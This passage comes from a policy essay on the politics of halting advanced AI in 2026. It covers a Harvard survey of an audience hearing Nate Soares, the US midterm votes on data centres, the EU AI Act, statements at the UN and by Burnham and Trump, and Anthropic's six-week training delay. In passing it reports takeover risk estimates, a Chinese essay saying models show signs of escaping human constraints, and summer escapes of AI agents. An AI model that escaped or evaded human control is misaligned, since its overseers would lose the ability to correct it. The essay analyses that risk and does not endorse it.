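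A survey at Harvard provides better evidence about what happens when people hear the argument at length. Nate Soares spoke there about his book in March 2026, and the physicist Greg Kestin, who led the conversation, surveyed the audience before and after. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in both surveys. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, assuming companies went on largely unimpeded, which is the probability called d0 earlier.

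Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reported that the median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The jump looks bigger than it is, because the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer at all. The changes depended heavily on how much people already knew:

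| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers reacted much as Yudkowsky's friends had described. But they had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of its authors co-wrote the study. Some may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The fall among experts was two people out of ten, so it shows very little, though the lack of any rise is discouraging for anyone who hopes that governments will follow expert opinion.

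### What voters did with the worry

In the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, AI was a visible issue for the first time. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local contests about data centres that Mills (2026) counted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have made building easier. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

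The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans had all taken a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms, but their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of the Republicans whom the AI groups supported lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Democrats did well in general and won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of those Republicans might have lost whether or not the AI industry supported them.

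Pollsters reported different figures for how much AI mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told Mills's panel that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both figures can be right, because an issue can matter to voters without deciding their vote. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and voted Republican anyway.

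Very little of this public concern was about superintelligence. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered why anyone needed more of them when GPS and Netflix already worked.

A politician can satisfy these voters by getting the data centre built somewhere else. That would do nothing to prevent extinction if Yudkowsky is right. In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that stopping one company, one researcher or one country's data centres wouldn't change where AI is heading, and that only a global treaty on the specialised hardware would. Local votes on data centres could still slow the industry a little if enough places refuse them, and politicians have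 learned from these votes that opposing AI companies can be popular.

### What governments have made binding

American federal policy has become looser since 2023. President Biden's executive order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Support in Congress for stricter rules had already weakened. The 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, who called licences for the most advanced AI "the wrong path" and said his colleagues no longer expected an army of evil robots.

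In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. *Have we already lost?* notes that the public broadly supported the bill. New York did pass a law, the RAISE Act. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an endorsement of the state legislator behind it, calls it the strongest AI safety law in the country. As the endorsement describes it, the act mainly requires the leading companies to publish detailed assessments of catastrophic risks and a plan for reducing them.

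The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its maker to assess and reduce that risk. The MIRI draft would ban training such a model, because it caps training at a tenth of that compute.

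The difficulty in Washington may be partly ignorance. *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to search for statements by members of Congress and found nothing substantial about AI from 151 of them, more than a quarter of the total. It concluded that awareness of AGI was not widespread and that both parties were fixated on China. The study predates the summer's escapes of AI agents and the warnings from inside the companies, so a new one might have different results.

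Voters don't expect much of their government either. In a Fox News poll reported in *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Neither party can yet expect to win many votes by promising to halt AI, although either could still take the lead on the issue by trying first.

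### What leaders have said

In the third week of September 2026, AI was a main subject at the UN General Assembly. Aguirre (2026) recounts the week in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday António Guterres, the Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

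Guterres made a more definite request in November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He wanted countries to develop a framework within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council the next day that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to check their risks. In that speech he asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but not one on the training of more powerful AI.

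The summit's other requests show that poorer countries may see the problem differently. Participants wanted an initiative to keep advanced AI under human control, but they also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs so that every country would have some computing power. Under a halt, inspectors would track those chips. A halt and shared pools are compatible if the pools are small or only run existing models. Negotiators would still have to persuade countries with hardly any chips to accept limits designed for countries with millions.

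Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants Britain to broker an agreement. At the UN in September, he offered to be an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction (Self 2026, *Burnham*). His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that humans must always retain control.

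*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham reads from a letter he had received the day before the debate from the government's AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this seemed to be speeding up development, and that nobody knew how far it would go. Burnham called the day of the debate the start of a new conversation about AI. He chose to quote a warning from the government's own experts, which fits Shulman's view better than the idea that leaders follow the polls.

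Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, would cover people's ability to intervene in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These measures are useful, but they don't include a promise to stop. Taken literally, the principle that humans must always keep control would forbid building any AI that nobody knows how to control, which is most of what Yudkowsky wants. But governments could also decide that a company has a control plan and let it continue.

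The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is similarly mild. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

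A halt depends most on the United States and China. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay doesn't bind anyone, but because the journal represents the party, its publication is evidence against the claim that China would never take the danger seriously.

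Trump's position changed several times in the autumn:

- On 14 September he called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).
- The same month he had a group of executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).
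- On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under his director of national intelligence. The Washington Examiner covered it in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).
- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Reuters reported this in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
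- On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Five statements from a politician who often changes his mind are not enough to show a trend. His remark about guardrails is the most interesting, because a halt that also bound China would meet his condition better than any purely American law could, though he has not drawn that conclusion himself.

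### Anthropic's six weeks

The clearest case of anyone halting AI work came from a company, Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

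In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the delay's length. Such a low figure makes sense because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and its competitors don't stop at all. The estimate roughly quantifies Yudkowsky's claim that stopping one company changes almost nothing.

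The six-week delay could still do more than postpone training if Anthropic fixes a serious security problem in that time or if other companies follow. It also shows that a leading company can put off a large training run without collapsing, which is evidence against the view that a pause is unthinkable.

The table compares these measures with the terms in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. A dash means that there is no limit to maintain.

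| Measure | Binding | Worldwide | Indefinite | Monitored | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's halt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Governments track every GPU | By airstrike if necessary |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Companies serving the EU | Yes | Commission can evaluate models | Fines, loss of market access |
| Declaration by 22 countries | No | 22 countries | – | – | – |
| US executives' agreement | No | No | – | Mostly by the companies | No |
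| Paris Call | No | 6 countries, 10 companies | – | Outside tests "where appropriate" | No |
| Guterres's framework | Undecided | Proposed for all UN members | – | Independent oversight | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided | Proposed through the G20 | – | Independent checks | Undecided |
| Anthropic's delay | No | One company | At least six weeks | By Anthropic | No |

The AI Act has most of the features of a halt, but it lets companies build AI as capable as they like if they manage the risks. Only Anthropic's delay postpones a large training run, but it has almost none of the other features of a halt.

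### What the pessimists made of it

AI pessimists disagreed in 2026 about the main obstacle to binding limits on AI. Gabriel Alfour designed a campaign for ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers to prevent superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most politicians and ordinary people have never heard of the danger, and that policy organisations waste time trying to look respectable because they think persuasion is the hard part. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which otherwise disagrees with Alfour's approach, reports that three ControlAI staff got more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures in public. This partly supports his argument, although public backing is easier to get than a law.

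In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman (2026) argues that informing politicians isn't enough. The essay appeared on LessWrong in April as a reply to Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Yudkowsky opens by saying that all law rests on force, then defends a treaty and rejects violence by individuals. Kuperman asks how anyone expects to get such a treaty without a political movement that can threaten politicians' seats.

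Kuperman's evidence is that Congress often ignores what voters want. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it is still illegal under federal law. More Americans have favoured than opposed ending the embargo on Cuba since 1999, and it continues. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, but the government didn't ban its main remaining form until 2024. These are hand-picked failures, and Congress sometimes acts quickly when it is frightened. But the marijuana example is a worse sign for limits on AI than Kuperman suggests, because many states legalised the drug without Congress, and a state can't arrange a worldwide halt by itself.

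Kuperman wanted Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, to run for president. One commenter preferred a plan with a 10% chance of getting a likely winner to accept a treaty over one with a 1% chance of electing a committed supporter. Kuperman answered that the two plans aren't alternatives, because ordinary politicians won't act until a campaign has shown them that voters care. The midterms support part of his argument. As Mamo pointed out to Mills's panel, Governors Abbott of Texas and Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. But no one faced comparable pressure to support a treaty.

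Kuperman wrote the title to match Yudkowsky's views but is much less sure of extinction than Yudkowsky is. The founder of Sapiens First, a new campaign group, is closer to Yudkowsky in tone. In *A political movement will save us from extinction*, the founder writes that superintelligence is extremely near and that "our politics is not ready".

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who tentatively puts the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries about as hard as it does today, with perhaps ten people in each company working to put safety measures in place. He puts it at about 7% with a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. Each extra percentage point in the chance of such an agreement would lower his estimate by about 0.4 points. According to the essay, the release of Claude Fable 5 in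 June brought a brief period of attention, and policymakers still worry about the wrong risks, but campaigners now have a chance to change that.

In April, *Have we already lost?* gave reasons for hope besides the public's distrust of AI. One was that real incidents make people more reasonable than abstract arguments do. Another was that European governments had become more willing to defy the United States and might take drastic action if they came to believe in the danger. The events of the summer and autumn support the first reason quite well. European leaders have so far called for stronger controls but have not taken drastic action.

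A commenter on that post worried that AI would become a party issue by the 2028 election, and there are already signs of this. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The US needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to approve a treaty, so a treaty to halt AI that appealed to only one party would probably fail there even if most voters wanted it.

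### Two readings of the same three years

The hopeful reading is that much has changed since Yudkowsky's interviews in early 2023. By the end of 2026, warnings about losing control of AI had come from a British prime minister, the UN Secretary-General and the Chinese Communist Party's own journal, and most Americans wanted AI to slow down. Aguirre called the speeches at the UN an inspiring "groundswell" that should end the idea that disaster is inevitable, though he too wanted practical steps, including a halt to AI that improves itself. On this view, laws come after official warnings and public concern, so it is too early to expect them.

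On a pessimistic view, governments have had more than three years to act and have not forbidden anyone to build a more capable AI. Leaders can give speeches about human control without upsetting a company or a rival country, so the speeches are weak evidence of what they would do if it required a sacrifice.

A speech is weaker evidence of a coming halt if it was likely to be given anyway. Suppose leaders would give speeches like these in 95% of the futures that lead to a halt and in 50% of the others. Hearing them should raise the near-certain pessimist's h from 1% to about 1.9% and lower the catastrophe estimate from 97.5% to 97.1%. Serious talks between the United States and China on a compute ceiling might happen in 60% of the futures that lead to a halt but only 3% of the others, so if they began, h would rise from 1% to about 17% and the estimate would fall to about 90%. The percentages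 are invented, but they show why a pessimist can welcome everything that happened in the autumn of 2026 and hardly change their estimate.

I think the gloomy reading fits the evidence better so far, mainly because American federal rules weakened while the public grew more worried. The hopeful reading will get a harder test once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Trump could veto any limit they pass, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house, so a binding American limit before 2029 needs either many Republican votes or Trump to change his mind again.
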